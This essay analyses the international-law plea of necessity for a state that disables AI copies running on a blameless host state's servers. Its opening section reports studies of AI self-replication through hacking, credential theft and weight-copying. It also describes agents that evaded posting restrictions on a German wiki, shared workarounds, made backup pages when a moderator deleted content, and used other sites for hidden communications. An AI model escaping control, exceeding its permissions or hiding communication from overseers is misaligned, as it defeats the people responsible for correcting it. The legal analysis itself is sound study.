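# Necessity as a legal ground for acting against an AI system on the servers of a state that is not at fault

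## A dangerous AI system on another state's servers

Necessity is a plea in the law of state responsibility, the part of international law that determines when a state must answer for breaking its obligations. A state that pleads necessity argues that breaking an obligation was the only way to protect one of its essential interests from a grave and imminent peril. The plea might apply when a dangerous AI system is running on servers in a country whose government did not put it there and does not know it exists. Another country, which the system is harming, may want to wipe those servers without asking. Doing so would normally infringe the rights of the country where the servers are located, and the usual excuse, that the other state broke the law first, is not available.

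### How a system comes to run where no government put it

An AI system consists of the model's weights, which are a large file of numbers, and ordinary software that passes instructions to the model and carries out its commands. Anyone who has both can run them on any sufficiently powerful machine. An agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by operating software itself, can get onto a machine abroad in roughly three ways. It can rent one, since cloud companies hire out computing power by the hour to customers they never meet. It can use the stolen login of an existing customer, for whom an unusual bill may be the only early sign. Or it can break into a poorly secured server and install a copy of itself there. The local government has no part in any of this, and to the data-centre operator the activity may look like a customer's ordinary heavy use.

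To replicate, an AI system must do more than get onto a new machine. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, divides the ability to replicate into four parts: obtaining the model's own weights, installing them on new machines, finding the money or computing power to run the copies, and keeping access while people try to regain control.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the break-in route. Models had to find a weakness in a web application, take credentials from the machine behind it and start a working copy on that machine. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, though it was copying Qwen's publicly downloadable weights rather than its own. Of the previous generation, Opus 4 succeeded in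 6% and GPT-5 in none. A successful copy could then attack another machine. According to Live in the Future, a blog that covered the work, copies in one run passed through virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

If the machines had belonged to strangers, four governments would have had an unknown AI system on their territory. But they were test machines that the researchers had made vulnerable on purpose, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026). Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes an outside expert, O'Reilly, who knew of nobody who had done this "in the wild" with a locally run language model. Prompting matters too. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai saw 11 of 32 models copy themselves, but the models did so after instructions such as "prevent yourself from being killed",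 according to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026).

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published the most recent evidence, which concerned cheap household devices such as off-brand television boxes. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) reports the company's warning that small models might be able to replicate by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate. That is an extrapolation by a company that builds such models. In the tests, only GLM-5.2 completed the whole cycle, and Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* notes that it did so on emulated devices with an access port that required no authentication. The same article gives Anthropic's estimate that a large network of hijacked boxes would amount to about 133,000 copies, with the combined computing power of at most some 40 top-end graphics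 processors. These copies would be weak, slow, and spread across homes in many countries, and the lack of a single host state would make every legal question below harder.

As of mid-October 2026, the individual steps are well established, and the full chain works against targets that researchers have left unsecured. Nobody appears to have documented an AI system that escaped its developer and kept itself running on strangers' servers, let alone one that threatened a state from there.

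### The German website

A milder incident did happen in the spring of 2026, when agents from OpenAI began writing to DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone may edit. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The researchers who had found the traces published their own account the same day, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The agents first tried to edit the wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to a summary by tbreak, a technology site.

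OpenAI had probably given the agents hard research questions and let them read the web but not post to it. They found a way to post anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts. When a moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backup pages. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the Reuters story, in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. It classed the episode as misalignment, the field's word for a system not doing what its makers intended. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* collects the findings of six sets of investigators, who all put the number of other sites above ten.

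The incident did not come very close to endangering a state. Satter and Seetharaman judge that the agents' behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam, and the damage they report is the hours the wiki's operator spent cleaning up. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes. Even if he is right, the victim was a hobby site that no water supply, bank or ministry depended on.

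The agents also ran elsewhere and only left text on the wiki's server. Much of their traffic came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, so wiping the wiki would have deleted the text without stopping the agents. OpenAI seems to have been able to stop them itself, which left nothing for a foreign government to do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity ended abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had noticed and shut the agents down.

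The case is more useful for judging whether a government would know about an AI system on its territory. The agents were active for roughly two months, and the public heard of it in September. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it an incident report but, Nolan writes, would not say when the report arrived. The location is also less clear than the headlines suggest, because "German" describes the wiki's language and the man who provides its hosting space lives in Austria. If thousands of posts on an open page could go unreported for that long, a government could plausibly overlook some rented machines in a private building.

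More serious incidents in 2026 included the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website. Tsvetelina van Benthem observes in *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, that all of these incidents have so far concerned companies, or companies and governments, and none has become a matter between states.

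### Three states, and a dispute about sovereignty

A case like this would involve up to three states. The *host state* has the servers on its territory. The *acting state* is the one under threat, which disables the servers without the host state's consent, or wants to. The *home state* is where the AI system's developer is based and regulated. One country can fill two of these roles. If an American system threatened the United States from servers abroad, the United States would be both the acting state and the home state.

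The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, set out the rules on state responsibility in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments, but lawyers widely treat them as a statement of custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. Under Article 2, conduct is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to a state, meaning that the law counts it as the state's own, and breaches one of that state's international obligations.

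If the acting state's own cyber agency wipes the servers, the act is easy to attribute to that state, but it is harder to establish that it breaches international law. Sovereignty gives a state authority over its territory and what stands on it, including a server that a foreign company owns and an unknown customer rents. Governments disagree about whether interfering with that server from abroad is unlawful in itself.

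*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts states into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computer systems on a state's territory violates its sovereignty, whatever the effects. Most Western states accept that sovereignty is a rule, but require physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions before they consider it violated. They follow the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study by a group of experts. The United Kingdom and the United States have left themselves more freedom to act. The United States has avoided a clear commitment, while the United Kingdom says outright that no such rule yet exists.

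Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, set out the British position in a 2018 speech that Just Security excerpted. He said he could not derive a specific prohibition on cyber activity from the general principle of sovereignty. His successor Braverman repeated the point in 2022, in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, and said that Britain instead applies the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide freely. Her examples of operations that would break this rule include making hospital computers stop working, cutting power to homes and banks, and disrupting vote-counting systems.

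On the British view, an operation that stops an AI system on a rented server without touching anything the host state's public services depend on may well break no rule. It would then need no excuse, so necessity would not arise. Most states reject this view of sovereignty, as a Lawfare commentary noted after Braverman's speech. Kurosaki thinks custom is moving towards the strict French and African position, though he concedes that custom does not form by majority vote. The two governments holding out are among those most able to carry out such an operation, so a state that acted remotely might deny any breach and plead necessity only as a fallback.

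### What Article 25 demands

Where there is a breach, the acting state needs what the Articles call a circumstance precluding wrongfulness: a ground on which the law does not treat the act as wrongful. Consent is one, and self-defence is another. Countermeasures, which answer an earlier wrong by the state they target, are a third. Necessity, in Article 25, is the one that matters most when the host has neither agreed to anything nor done anything. The Commission worded the article as a prohibition with an exception, so a state may not rely on necessity unless it meets every condition:

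- **Essential interest:** the act protects an interest that is essential to the acting state.
- **Grave and imminent peril:** the danger to that interest is both serious and close.
- **Only way:** no other means, including a lawful but slower or costlier one, would protect the interest.
- **No serious impairment:** the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation runs, or of the international community as a whole.
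- **No exclusion:** the obligation in question does not itself rule out necessity.
- **No contribution:** the acting state has not contributed to the situation of necessity.

Several governments have said that they would apply the plea of necessity to cyber operations. CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects their statements in *Plea of necessity*. The Dutch statement of 2019 is among the most concrete. The Netherlands counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. It accepts that non-physical damage, such as severe shocks to the financial markets, can qualify, but an impediment or inconvenience is not enough. Sweden adds that the plea will only rarely be available.

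A host state is blameless if the AI system's conduct is not attributable to it and it has broken no duty of its own in the matter. If the host's intelligence service were directing the system, the system's conduct would be attributable to the host, just as Braverman says a state answers for a criminal gang whose cyber operations it directs or controls. If the host knew of the system and did nothing, it might be in breach of due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its territory.

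A host state can be legally blameless despite thin regulation and a careless data-centre industry, provided that it has broken no obligation. A private company's carelessness does not become the state's conduct merely because the company operates there. A state that was blameless when it knew nothing of the AI system may lose that status if someone warns it and it chooses to ignore the warning. Any fault of the home state is a separate matter and does not pass to the host.

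### An invented case: States A, B and C

Nothing like the following hypothetical case has happened. Copies of an AI system are running on 300 rented machines in a commercial data centre in State B and disrupting the water and payment systems of State A. B's government knows nothing about this. The company that developed the system is in State C. A can stop the copies remotely in two ways, by wiping the 300 machines or by destroying the power supply of the building, which also houses other customers' machines, as most commercial data centres do.

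A is the acting state, B the host state and C the home state. On these facts B is blameless, because nothing connects its government to the system and it has had no warning. A's interest is probably the easiest part of the case, because water and banking are both on the Dutch list. The gravity of the peril depends on facts the example leaves open. A city losing its safe water would be far more serious than the nuisance of a day of failed card payments.

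A's two options, wiping the machines remotely and destroying their power supply, differ sharply in law. France and the African Union would consider the wipe a breach from the moment A enters the machines. States that follow the Tallinn Manual would very likely consider it a breach too, because the machines stop working, though A might argue that a server which runs again after a fresh installation has lost little. A British lawyer could say that wiping 300 machines rented by an unknown customer does not coerce B in anything B is entitled to decide, so A has nothing to excuse. That argument is weaker if the wipe spreads to a neighbouring machine that runs a hospital's records. It gives A almost no help if A destroys the power supply, because doing so physically damages B's territory, cuts off every other customer in the building, and raises the question of whether A has used force.

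## Why necessity requires no wrongdoing by the host

State A would have an easier case if State B had wronged it. For example, if B's own intelligence service had installed the AI system that is disrupting A's water and payments, A could take countermeasures. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) explains why A cannot take countermeasures against a blameless host but can still invoke necessity.

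### Why countermeasures do not reach a blameless host

A countermeasure is a form of pressure in which the injured state stops performing some obligation that it owes to the wrongdoer until the wrongdoer ends its breach and makes reparation. Both then go back to performing as before. Punishment is not a permitted aim. The injured state must first demand that the wrongdoer comply, and it must offer to negotiate. The Commission treats an earlier internationally wrongful act as a fundamental prerequisite for countermeasures. B has broken no obligation, so A has nothing to enforce against it, even though B could help, for instance by ordering the data centre to switch the machines off.

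A wrong by another state does not entitle A to take countermeasures against B. Suppose State C, where the developer is based, had breached a duty to A by letting the company release the system carelessly. A could then take countermeasures against C, perhaps by suspending a trade agreement. It still could not wipe machines in B on that ground, because A owes B a duty to respect its sovereignty, and C's misconduct does not release A from that duty. The International Law Commission draws this rule from the *Cysne* arbitration of 1930 between Portugal and Germany. The tribunal held that a state may take reprisals only against the state that provoked them, so Germany had no defence for what it had done to Portugal. That case concerned armed reprisals in wartime, but the Commission applies the same principle to peaceful countermeasures.

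Third states have to accept the side effects of measures taken against another state. If A suspends trade with C and a supplier in B goes bankrupt as a result, B cannot complain, because the supplier lost business but A breached no obligation to B. A state that enters machines on B's territory, however, violates B's rights, at least in the view of governments that regard such entry as a breach.

Even a state that can respond to another state's wrongdoing may therefore also need to plead necessity for the effects on third states. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, notes that defensive cyber operations often have unintended effects in third states because networks are interconnected. His example is a state shutting down foreign infrastructure that a whole region relies on for communication. The shutdown might be a lawful countermeasure against one country but still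 breach obligations owed to its neighbours.

A state that takes countermeasures also risks blaming the wrong government. According to the Commission, it acts at its own peril and answers for its conduct if its view of who did wrong turns out to be unfounded. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, point out that a state under cyber attack cannot always identify the source, and that attackers sometimes pose as somebody else. When an AI system rents its own machines, their location is very weak evidence of who is behind the system. If A wiped the machines because it honestly but wrongly believed that B was running them, the countermeasure would be unlawful, however reasonable the belief had looked.

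### Danger in place of fault

Necessity does not involve this inquiry. Schaller quotes the international lawyers Robin Geiß and Henning Lahmann: "the question is not who or what caused the situation", only what will avert the danger. The International Law Commission makes the same point when it contrasts necessity with consent, self-defence and countermeasures, which depend on the other state having agreed to the act, attacked or committed a wrong. Necessity arises when a state cannot protect an essential interest without breaching an obligation it owes to someone else. A storm, a criminal gang or a piece of software can create that conflict. The danger must be grave and imminent, and the breach must be the only way to avert it, but neither condition refers to the host's behaviour.

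The cases the Commission collects support this. In 1832 Portugal took British subjects' property, which a treaty protected, to feed troops putting down disturbances at home. Nobody suggested that Britain had caused the disturbances. The British government's own legal advice was that its treaties with Portugal were not so "stubborn and unbending" as to deny Portugal the means indispensable to its safety. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas because unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate the seals, and it explained the ban to the British ambassador as an urgent provisional measure. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground outside British waters and was spilling oil towards the English coast.

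These precedents help show that necessity requires no fault, since Portugal, Russia and Britain did not need to accuse the other state of anything. They are weaker support for action inside another country. Russia acted on the high seas, and the tanker Britain bombed lay outside any state's territory. Britain also offered no legal justification for the bombing, though no government protested.

Classical writers from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, among them Gentili, Grotius and Vattel, regarded necessity as a natural right of states, linked to self-preservation. The modern plea no longer rests on that idea, and it also covers interests that fall well short of the state's survival. Schaller draws both points from a 1980 addendum on necessity to the eighth report on state responsibility by Roberto Ago, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject (the member who prepares the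 drafts).

The change helps State A. In the *Russian Indemnity* case of 1912, the Ottoman Empire blamed its desperate finances for its late payment to Russia, which was entitled to the money. The tribunal accepted the argument in principle but rejected it on the facts, because paying the relatively small sum of 6 million francs would not have endangered the empire's existence. The Commission reads the award as requiring that compliance be "self-destructive". A country can survive a week without card payments, and probably even the loss of one city's water supply, so A might well have failed that test. Under Article 25, it has to show that the interest is essential and the peril grave, which is easier but still difficult.

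### Consent, force majeure and distress

Three of the other circumstances precluding wrongfulness require no wrongdoing by B, and each is in some respect less demanding than necessity.

Consent would be A's best legal ground if B had given it. The International Law Commission requires a state to actually express its consent, so A cannot rely on the assumption that B would have agreed if asked. Permission from the data-centre operator does not count as B's consent. A police officer's agreement may not be enough either, because the person who consents must have authority to do so, and one question is whether A knew or should have known that the officer lacked it. Consent must also come before or during the act. If A wipes the machines at night and B approves the next morning, B has waived its right to complain. The result for A is much the same, but A could not have relied on that waiver when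 it acted.

Force majeure applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it materially impossible for a state to perform its obligation. The standard example is a military aircraft forced into foreign airspace by damage or bad weather. A's operators, by contrast, choose to enter B's servers. A is obliged to leave those servers alone, and it can always do so by not acting, even if the result at home is terrible.

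The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990 shows how narrow force majeure is. France had agreed with New Zealand to keep two of its officers on the island of Hao, removed them early, and pleaded force majeure among other grounds. The tribunal held that force majeure requires absolute and material impossibility, and that a duty becoming harder or more burdensome is not enough. A also could not plead force majeure if its wiping tool accidentally spread to a neighbouring hospital server because of A's own neglect.

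Distress comes closer to fitting this case, because it covers a deliberate act. It applies when an official has no other reasonable way to save his own life or the lives of people in his care, as when a captain takes a ship into foreign waters during a storm. The same tribunal accepted distress, by a majority, for the removal of one French officer, who had a real medical problem, but rejected it for the other, for whom the reasons given were a pregnancy examination and a dying father. The Commission requires a special relationship between the official and the people in danger, like a captain's with passengers, and leaves general emergencies to necessity. An operator at A's cyber agency has no such relationship with the people who drink the city's water. Distress also protects only human life, so it would not cover action to protect the payment system.

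That leaves A with Article 25, which covers a government's planned decision to break an obligation rather than lose an essential interest.

| | Countermeasures | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An earlier internationally wrongful act that injured the acting state | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, from any source |
| **Whose rights the act may infringe** | Only those of the state responsible for the wrong | Those of any state, including a blameless one, unless the act seriously impairs its essential interests |
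| **Need for attribution** | Yes: the harmful conduct must count as the target state's own, or the target must have broken a duty of its own | No |
| **Aim** | To make the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm | To protect the threatened interest |
| **Prior demand** | A demand to comply and an offer to negotiate | No formal demand, but a request for help if help could arrive in time |
| **Limits** | No force; proportionate to the injury; temporary and, as far as possible, reversible | Only way available; nothing beyond what is strictly necessary; no substantial contribution to the danger |
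| **Duty to pay** | Left open by Article 27, though a wrongdoer has a weak claim | Left open by Article 27, with a much stronger claim for an innocent state |

Article 25 does not require A to notify B before acting, and it would be odd to demand compliance from a state that owes nothing. But the Commission counts cooperation with other states among the "ways" of protecting an interest. If a telephone call to B would get the machines switched off before serious harm occurs, wiping them is not the only way, and the plea fails. A therefore has to ask B for help whenever there is time, or be able to explain why there was no time.

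A state taking a countermeasure should prefer disconnecting a machine from the network to erasing it, because a disconnection is easy to undo. Necessity has no separate rule on reversibility, but it covers only what the danger strictly requires. If disconnecting the machines would stop the copies just as well, necessity probably does not justify destroying the data on them.

### What the host's innocence costs the acting state

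Necessity is a dangerous plea because a state can invoke it against another state that has done nothing wrong. The International Law Commission describes Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in August 1914 as perhaps the classic abuse of the plea. Germany sought to justify the occupation as necessity, and Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg told the Reichstag that "necessity knows no law". This argument did not depend on anything Belgium had done, so Belgium's innocence was no obstacle to it. The Commission concludes that necessity will only rarely be available, and only within strict limits.

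Schaller thinks the danger of abuse is even greater in cyberspace. Incidents unfold quickly, their sources are hard to identify, and a state looking for a pretext to interfere with foreign infrastructure could usually find one. He quotes James Crawford, the Commission's last rapporteur on state responsibility, who placed necessity at the "outer edge of the tolerance of international law for otherwise wrongful conduct".

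This worry explains why Article 25 is worded as a prohibition with an exception, whereas Article 22, on countermeasures, is worded affirmatively. The negative wording affects interpretation, in that a doubtful case should go against the state that pleads necessity. It does not affect the burden of proof, since a state that relies on any of the six circumstances must make out its own case. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 uses affirmative wording instead, so that under its Rule 26 a state "may act" on necessity when the conditions hold. The text of the rule also omits two of those conditions, that the act must not seriously impair the other state's essential interests and that the acting state must not have contributed to the danger. Both appear in the manual's commentary, so Schaller sees no substantive difference, though an official who read only the rule might think it more permissive than Article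 25.

The bar on serious impairment does most to protect an innocent host. A countermeasure is judged mainly by the injury that the wrongdoer caused. B has caused none, so A's interest has to be weighed against B's. The Commission requires A's interest to outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, not only in A's view. If the data centre also runs the records of B's main hospitals, A's plea could fail even though the danger to A's water was real. This protection seems to be fairly modern. Schaller observes that neither side in the dispute of 1832 felt any need to weigh the competing interests.

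The rule on contribution is also stricter for necessity. A state is barred from invoking force majeure or distress only if the situation is "due to" its own conduct, but it cannot invoke necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. The International Law Commission says it chose the more categorical wording for necessity because that plea needs to be more narrowly confined.

### A lawful act or a forgiven wrong

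Even if A meets every condition, lawyers disagree about whether necessity justifies its act or only excuses it. A justification makes an act lawful, as when a fire crew breaks down a neighbour's door to reach a blaze. An excuse leaves the act wrong but relieves the person who did it of responsibility. Someone who hands over an employer's money at gunpoint, for example, would be excused.

The Commission never chose between justification and excuse. It writes that the circumstances provide "a justification or excuse", and elsewhere in the commentary it refers to "the excuse of necessity". The structure of the Articles fits a justification better. The heading is "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", and under Article 1 every internationally wrongful act entails responsibility, which leaves no obvious room for a wrongful act for which no state is responsible. But the Commission also quotes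 the International Court of Justice in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case as saying that a successful plea would not mean the state had complied with its obligations, only that it would not incur responsibility. That sounds more like an excuse. The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal combined both ideas when it described the draft article as one that "allegedly authorizes a State to take unlawful action".

Experts disagree on the related question of whether necessity is still a right or merely suspends responsibility for a time, according to Arimatsu and Schmitt, who take no position. They consider self-defence and countermeasures easier to classify because a state has a right to both. Sarah Heathcote, whom Schaller cites, argues that necessity is not a right and only permits a state, in some circumstances, to leave an obligation unperformed for a time.

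The disagreement bears on what B may do if its engineers notice the intrusion halfway through and want to block it. B can probably lock A out of machines on its own territory on either reading. It can clearly resist an excused wrong, and it must stand aside for a lawful entry only if A has a right that B is bound to respect. The International Law Commission says that circumstances precluding wrongfulness operate "as a shield rather than a sword", so they protect A from a claim but do not entitle it to B's submission. B's own due diligence duty might restrain it, however. Once its engineers understand what is on the 300 machines, B could lose its status as a blameless host if it keeps A out of them and does nothing else.

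Retaliating with a countermeasure is a different matter, because B would be breaking an obligation to A, for example by disabling the computers of A's cyber agency. If A's act was lawful, the countermeasure would itself be wrongful. On the excuse reading, A's act was wrongful but A is not responsible for it. Article 49 allows countermeasures only against a state that is *responsible* for a wrongful act, in order to make it cease and repair, so B would have no duty to enforce. On both readings, B is probably limited to retorsion, which is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as expelling A's diplomats or ending a voluntary aid programme.

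The choice between justification and excuse may matter more to states that help A. Under Article 16 of the Articles, a state can be responsible for knowingly aiding another state's wrongful act. State D, for example, might lend A its access to B's networks. If A's act was justified, it was lawful, and D did not aid a wrongful act. If A's act was wrongful but excused, D might need an excuse of its own.

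In a real dispute, B would more likely attack A's plea of necessity by denying that the danger was imminent or that wiping the machines was the only way to stop it. If B is right, A's act was wrongful on any theory, and B may take countermeasures after making its demand. B bears the risk of being mistaken, just as A would have borne the risk of misjudging B.

### What the acting state still owes

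Necessity only suspends A's obligation. Under Article 27(a), the duty to comply returns as soon as, and to the extent that, the danger has passed. If A has dealt with 250 of the machines and the remaining 50 are no longer a threat, A must stop there. It cannot leave a backdoor in B's network in case the copies return, because a merely possible future danger does not satisfy Article 25.

Article 27(b) provides that relying on any of the circumstances is "without prejudice" to the question of compensation for material loss, which leaves open whether A must pay. Some members had wanted the provision to go further. In June 1980, shortly before the International Law Commission's *1618th Meeting* (1980), one speaker called it indispensable to indemnify the "innocent State" and proposed a paragraph under which a successful plea would not remove the obligation to make good the damage.

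The final text is more cautious because it applies to all six circumstances. A state that launched an armed attack has a weak claim to compensation for what its victim did in lawful self-defence, and a state that consented to an operation may have agreed to bear the loss. The Commission thought the range of situations too wide for a detailed scheme. It still defended the principle on the ground that, without the possibility of compensation, a state might shift the burden of defending its own interests "onto an innocent third State", a description that fits B closely.

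Payment would not prove that A had acted wrongfully, so it does not settle whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. The International Law Commission distinguishes this compensation from the reparation a wrongdoer owes, and notes elsewhere that states sometimes have to pay for lawful conduct, such as taking property for a public purpose.

Compensation could be modest. "Material loss" is narrower than "damage" in the rest of the Articles, so B could seek the cost of rebuilding the machines and recovering lost data, but probably nothing for the affront to its sovereignty. The commentary refers to loss suffered by a state, which suggests that the data-centre company and its customers would depend on B to take up their claims. The Commission leaves A and B to agree on whether A will pay and how much, and Article 27 provides no formula if they cannot.

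## The case for acting under necessity

Supporters of necessity argue that a state whose water supply is failing should be able to stop the machines causing the failure, wherever they are, without having to accuse the host country of wrongdoing. Several governments have included necessity in their official statements on cyber operations, and some scholars think states should rely on it more.

### What governments have accepted

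Norway's 2021 statement, which CCDCOE reproduces along with seven others, comes closest to State A's case. Norway gives the example of infrastructure in a third country that someone is using for an internationally wrongful cyber operation. Under certain conditions, the injured state may launch its own operation to destroy or disrupt the first one, even if the third country has done nothing wrong and "even if this violates the territorial sovereignty of the third State".

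*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) illustrates this position with a scenario. Pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline begins to swing, and technicians expect the pipe to burst within hours. Specialists trace malware in the control systems to a server in a town near Moscow. They cannot tell who owns the server, but they could destroy it remotely. To plead necessity, Norway would not have to show that Russia was behind the operation, or even that Russia had neglected its due diligence duty. Lahmann expects the plea to matter most to smaller states, which often lack the surveillance networks needed to identify an attacker quickly.

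Norway's example does not quite fit an AI system that nobody directs, because the conduct of the copies in State B is not attributable to any state and so is not internationally wrongful. Norway's position probably still covers such a system, because the same passage includes perils "whether cyber in nature or not".

The Netherlands and Germany say less about the host, but they too allow a state to act without accusing anyone. According to the Dutch statement of 2019, a state need not determine the precise origin of the damage or whether another state can be held responsible, because the plea is mainly meant to let a state protect itself and limit its losses. Germany's paper of 2021 accepts "active counter-operations" in some situations that do not meet the requirements for countermeasures or self-defence, and it allows a state to act before establishing where an operation came from. Both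 governments also expect the acting state to have evidence of the danger. Neither describes a host known to be innocent, but both positions must cover one by implication, because a state that may act before it knows who is responsible will sometimes act against a blameless host.

France is more guarded, saying in its 2019 statement that it "does not rule out" pleading necessity, or distress, to protect a vital interest against a cyberattack that falls short of an armed attack. The measures must be peaceful and must not seriously harm a vital interest of the state concerned, and France reserves the decision to its political leaders. The statement also refers to cyberattacks that breach international law, which creates the same difficulty as Norway's example.

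The Czech Republic's 2024 statement, the most recent of the eight, requires that there be "no other real possibility" of dealing with the peril, but does not require that the damage be physical or that the state have finished assessing it. Sweden, Switzerland and Japan accept that the plea is available in cyberspace, but they do not describe a case or mention an innocent host. Japan accepts the plea in a single sentence that refers to the requirements of Article 25, which do not include fault by the host.

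### Silence, and other routes to the same result

As of September 2025, CCDCOE's collection contained no statement on necessity from the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Russia. Eight governments are also a minority of those that have published views on international law in cyberspace. Digital Watch, a site that follows digital diplomacy, reports that the chair of a UN working group counted 32 countries and two regional groupings with published positions, including Colombia's new one.

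The United Kingdom once objected that a plea of necessity would be "open to very serious abuse". Lahmann recounts that it did so in 1998, while the International Law Commission was still drafting the Articles. The United Kingdom also has less use for the plea than most states because of its view of sovereignty.

The New Zealand government reaches a similar result on narrower grounds. It accepts that territorial sovereignty is a rule that applies to cyber operations, but reads the rule as allowing necessary defensive measures "with minimally destructive effects" against malicious cyber actors. If that is right, A may not need to plead necessity to wipe the 300 machines, although destroying the building's power supply would hardly count as minimally destructive. This position is more generous to A than Article 25, because "necessary" here is part of the rule on sovereignty and does not require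 an essential interest or a grave peril. New Zealand updated its statement in June 2025. According to the foreign ministry's notice, *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025), the changes focused on collective countermeasures, due diligence and humanitarian law.

Other statements from 2025 are less helpful to A. *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Colombia, 2025) has a chapter on circumstances precluding wrongfulness that covers self-defence, countermeasures and retorsion but not necessity. The ministry says that the paper is not exhaustive, so the omission is not a rejection of necessity. The chapter deals only with operations "conducted by another State", so it does not cover an AI system that no state runs.

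CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025) summarises positions that Thailand and South Korea also published in 2025. Thailand holds that sovereignty applies in full and that a cyber operation can be wrongful even if it falls well short of force. On that view, A's wipe would be a breach that A would need a ground to justify. South Korea sympathises with injured states because attackers in cyberspace are often anonymous, but it stresses countermeasures, which A cannot use against a blameless B.

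### Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 contains the most detailed text supporting the plea of necessity. Schaller notes that the first edition, published in 2013, mentioned necessity only to distinguish it from countermeasures. The second edition gives it a separate rule, Rule 26, with seven pages of commentary. Under this rule, a state may respond to acts that pose a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest if responding is the only way to protect that interest. The manual's experts adopted all its rules by consensus and regard them as customary international law.

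According to the commentary, an interest is essential if it is "of fundamental and great importance" to the state. A peril is grave if it would destroy the interest or leave it largely dysfunctional, which excludes inconvenience, irritation and minor disruption. The peril is imminent if the last opportunity to prevent the harm is about to pass, a standard that Schaller considers easy to abuse.

The copies in B are already disrupting State A's water and payments, which raises a further difficulty. The International Law Commission wrote that in cases of necessity the peril "will not yet have occurred", which could suggest that A is too late to plead necessity. The Tallinn experts reject that reading and hold that the plea applies equally while an operation is under way. Arimatsu and Schmitt agree, because it would be odd to deny the plea to a state trying to prevent further harm. They seem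 right, since the next day's loss of water has not yet occurred.

The rule refers to "acts", and it is unclear whether software that nobody directs performs acts in the legal sense. This should matter little in practice, because A would rely on custom rather than the manual, and Article 25 requires a peril but does not require that an act cause it.

### Arimatsu and Schmitt's argument

Arimatsu and Schmitt think governments have focused on self-defence and countermeasures and neglected necessity, which is often easier to justify. Schmitt was the general editor of the Tallinn Manual, so his agreement with it is not independent support.

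In their main example, a group with no links to any government attacks one state from the territory of another. The territorial state cannot stop the group, so it has not breached its due diligence duty. The victim state therefore cannot take countermeasures against it, because countermeasures are allowed only in response to a wrongful act. But if the victim's essential interests are in grave danger and the other conditions for necessity are met, it can act against the group inside that territory without being responsible for infringing the territorial state's sovereignty. The same reasoning applies if the attacker is an AI system.

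Arimatsu and Schmitt concede that necessity is the most demanding of the three grounds in one respect. A state can plead it only to protect an essential interest, whereas it can take countermeasures over a minor interest and defend itself against an armed attack whatever the target. In other respects the plea is easier to satisfy. The harm need not approach the level of an armed attack, and it can consist entirely of systems that stop working. A state may also act before the harm occurs, which it cannot do with a countermeasure.

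A plea of necessity can help even when the attacker is known. Suppose a foreign state repeatedly cuts off a country's electricity for short periods without damaging anything. Governments disagree about whether this violates sovereignty, so the victim cannot be sure that a countermeasure would be lawful. It could still plead necessity if the peril were grave enough.

Arimatsu and Schmitt also think that the plea can reduce the risk of escalation. If states cannot get help from allies under necessity, they will be tempted to get it by describing serious cyber operations as armed attacks, which would be destabilising. State A could face the same temptation even without allies. If A could lawfully act only in self-defence, its lawyers would have a strong reason to find that an armed attack had taken place. Under necessity, A can tell B that it accuses B of nothing, will stop when the danger is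 over, and is willing to discuss compensation. This is perhaps the best policy argument for the plea, since A can deal with the danger while giving B as little reason as possible to retaliate.

### The argument by elimination

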